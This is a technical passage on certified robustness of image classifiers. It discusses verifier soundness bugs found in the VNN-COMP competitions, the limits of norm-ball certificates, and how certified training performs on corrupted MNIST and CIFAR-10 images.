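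The larger drawback is that the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The CIFAR-10 network has 35.95% certified accuracy at 36/255, about half of LipNeXt's 73.2%. The certifier's code is verified, but its proof still assumes that the network computes without rounding errors. Murray's later certifier removes that assumption and computes the constants in under 20 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic with tracked errors. A proof assistant has checked its theory, but not its Python code.

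### How competitions find bugs

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN are much larger programs, and the main public check on them is to run many tools on the same problems. At first, the organisers of VNN-COMP had to guess which tool was wrong when two disagreed. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes marking a tool wrong when its answer differed from all the others, and notes that the tool may have been right. Now a tool that reports a violation has to supply the counterexample. Under the 2026 rules described by Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

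*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists 35 errors each for the verifiers NeuralSAT and NNV, and one for α,β-CROWN. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists 403 for Marabou, and Kaulen and colleagues counted 437 for SobolBox in 2025. The counts include missing counterexamples, so not every error is a false proof, and all of NeuralSAT's errors came from misreading the constraints in one benchmark. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) describes large soundness bugs as rare but notes that few or none of the tools were sound under floating-point arithmetic.

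Rounding also complicates the judging. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by a tiny amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can refute another tool's proof only if it meets every constraint with no tolerance when the organisers rerun the network. The result in borderline cases can still depend on the software used for the rerun.

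Comparing tools cannot expose a false proof if no tool finds the counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported that it had verified every problem in a set of vision transformers, and no other tool could refute any of them. The organisers later traced the result to a fault in how Marabou used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides 26 networks containing 206 known counterexamples that standard attacks miss. Any tool that claims a proof on one of these problems must be wrong, and the benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Kaulen and colleagues name a stricter long-term goal of making every tool output a proof that a separate program can check.

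MN-BaB and OVAL rarely disagreed in the *CTBENCH* comparison, which gives some reassurance about the CIFAR-10 results. A bug in only one of them could hardly have changed those results much. The comparison would not reveal a problem with an assumption that both share, such as exact arithmetic.

### What a correct certificate does not cover

A certified prediction can be wrong. Murray's CIFAR-10 network has a real-arithmetic certificate for 46.12% of test images, but only 35.95% are both certified and correctly classified. More than a fifth of its certificates are for wrong predictions. A user with a new, unlabelled image cannot tell whether its certified prediction is wrong.

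An image that belongs to none of the classes can still receive a certificate. Tobler and colleagues' certifier uses only the class scores, so if a digit classifier strongly favours "7" for a photograph of a shoe, the "7" can be certified. Certified accuracy on a test set also does not predict certified accuracy on pictures from another camera or country.

Many harmless changes also fall outside the norm ball. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by ten grey levels is barely noticeable, but it exceeds the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and the change has an ℓ2 length of 2.17, about five times the largest usual ℓ2 radius. Moving or slightly rotating an MNIST digit turns some black pixels along its edges white, which changes them by nearly 1, more than the larger standard radius of 0.3. The certificates in the tables therefore do not cover new lighting or a tilted camera.

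Norm balls can be defended as a minimal test. Changing each pixel by two grey levels doesn't turn a cat into a dog, so a classifier whose prediction changes as a result is not robust in any useful sense. The test is also precise enough to allow proofs, unlike "any realistic change of lighting". This is a good argument for treating small-ball robustness as necessary, but not as sufficient. The argument is weaker at larger radii, where some attacked images no longer look like their original class. At 8/255, a network that passes the test also loses much of its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

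### Do certified networks cope better with other changes?

If certified training taught networks to rely on more stable features, they might also do better on changes that the proofs do not cover. *CTBENCH* tested this on MNIST-C, the MNIST test set with 15 kinds of corruption that were absent from the networks' training. The paper divides accuracy on the corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones.

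Certified training improved this ratio over standard training for most corruptions, sometimes by a lot. It helped more than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges, and less on images with stripes added. Both kinds of training failed on brightness changes, possibly because MNIST networks can become robust by treating nearly black pixels as black, which stops working when the whole background turns grey.

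The ranking of methods by certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with their ranking on the corrupted images of MNIST-C. Training for a radius of 0.3 instead of 0.1 also made little difference in most cases. Certified training may therefore improve performance on corrupted images through a side effect, such as smoother networks, rather than through the guarantee itself.

*CTBENCH* reports consistent results on CIFAR-10-C, the corresponding set of corrupted photographs, but a ratio is harder to interpret there because clean accuracies differ so much. The MTL-IBP network for 8/255 classifies 54.28% of clean images correctly, while standard training reaches 91.27%. Even if corruption did not reduce the certified network's accuracy, the standard network would be more accurate unless it lost over 40% of its clean accuracy.
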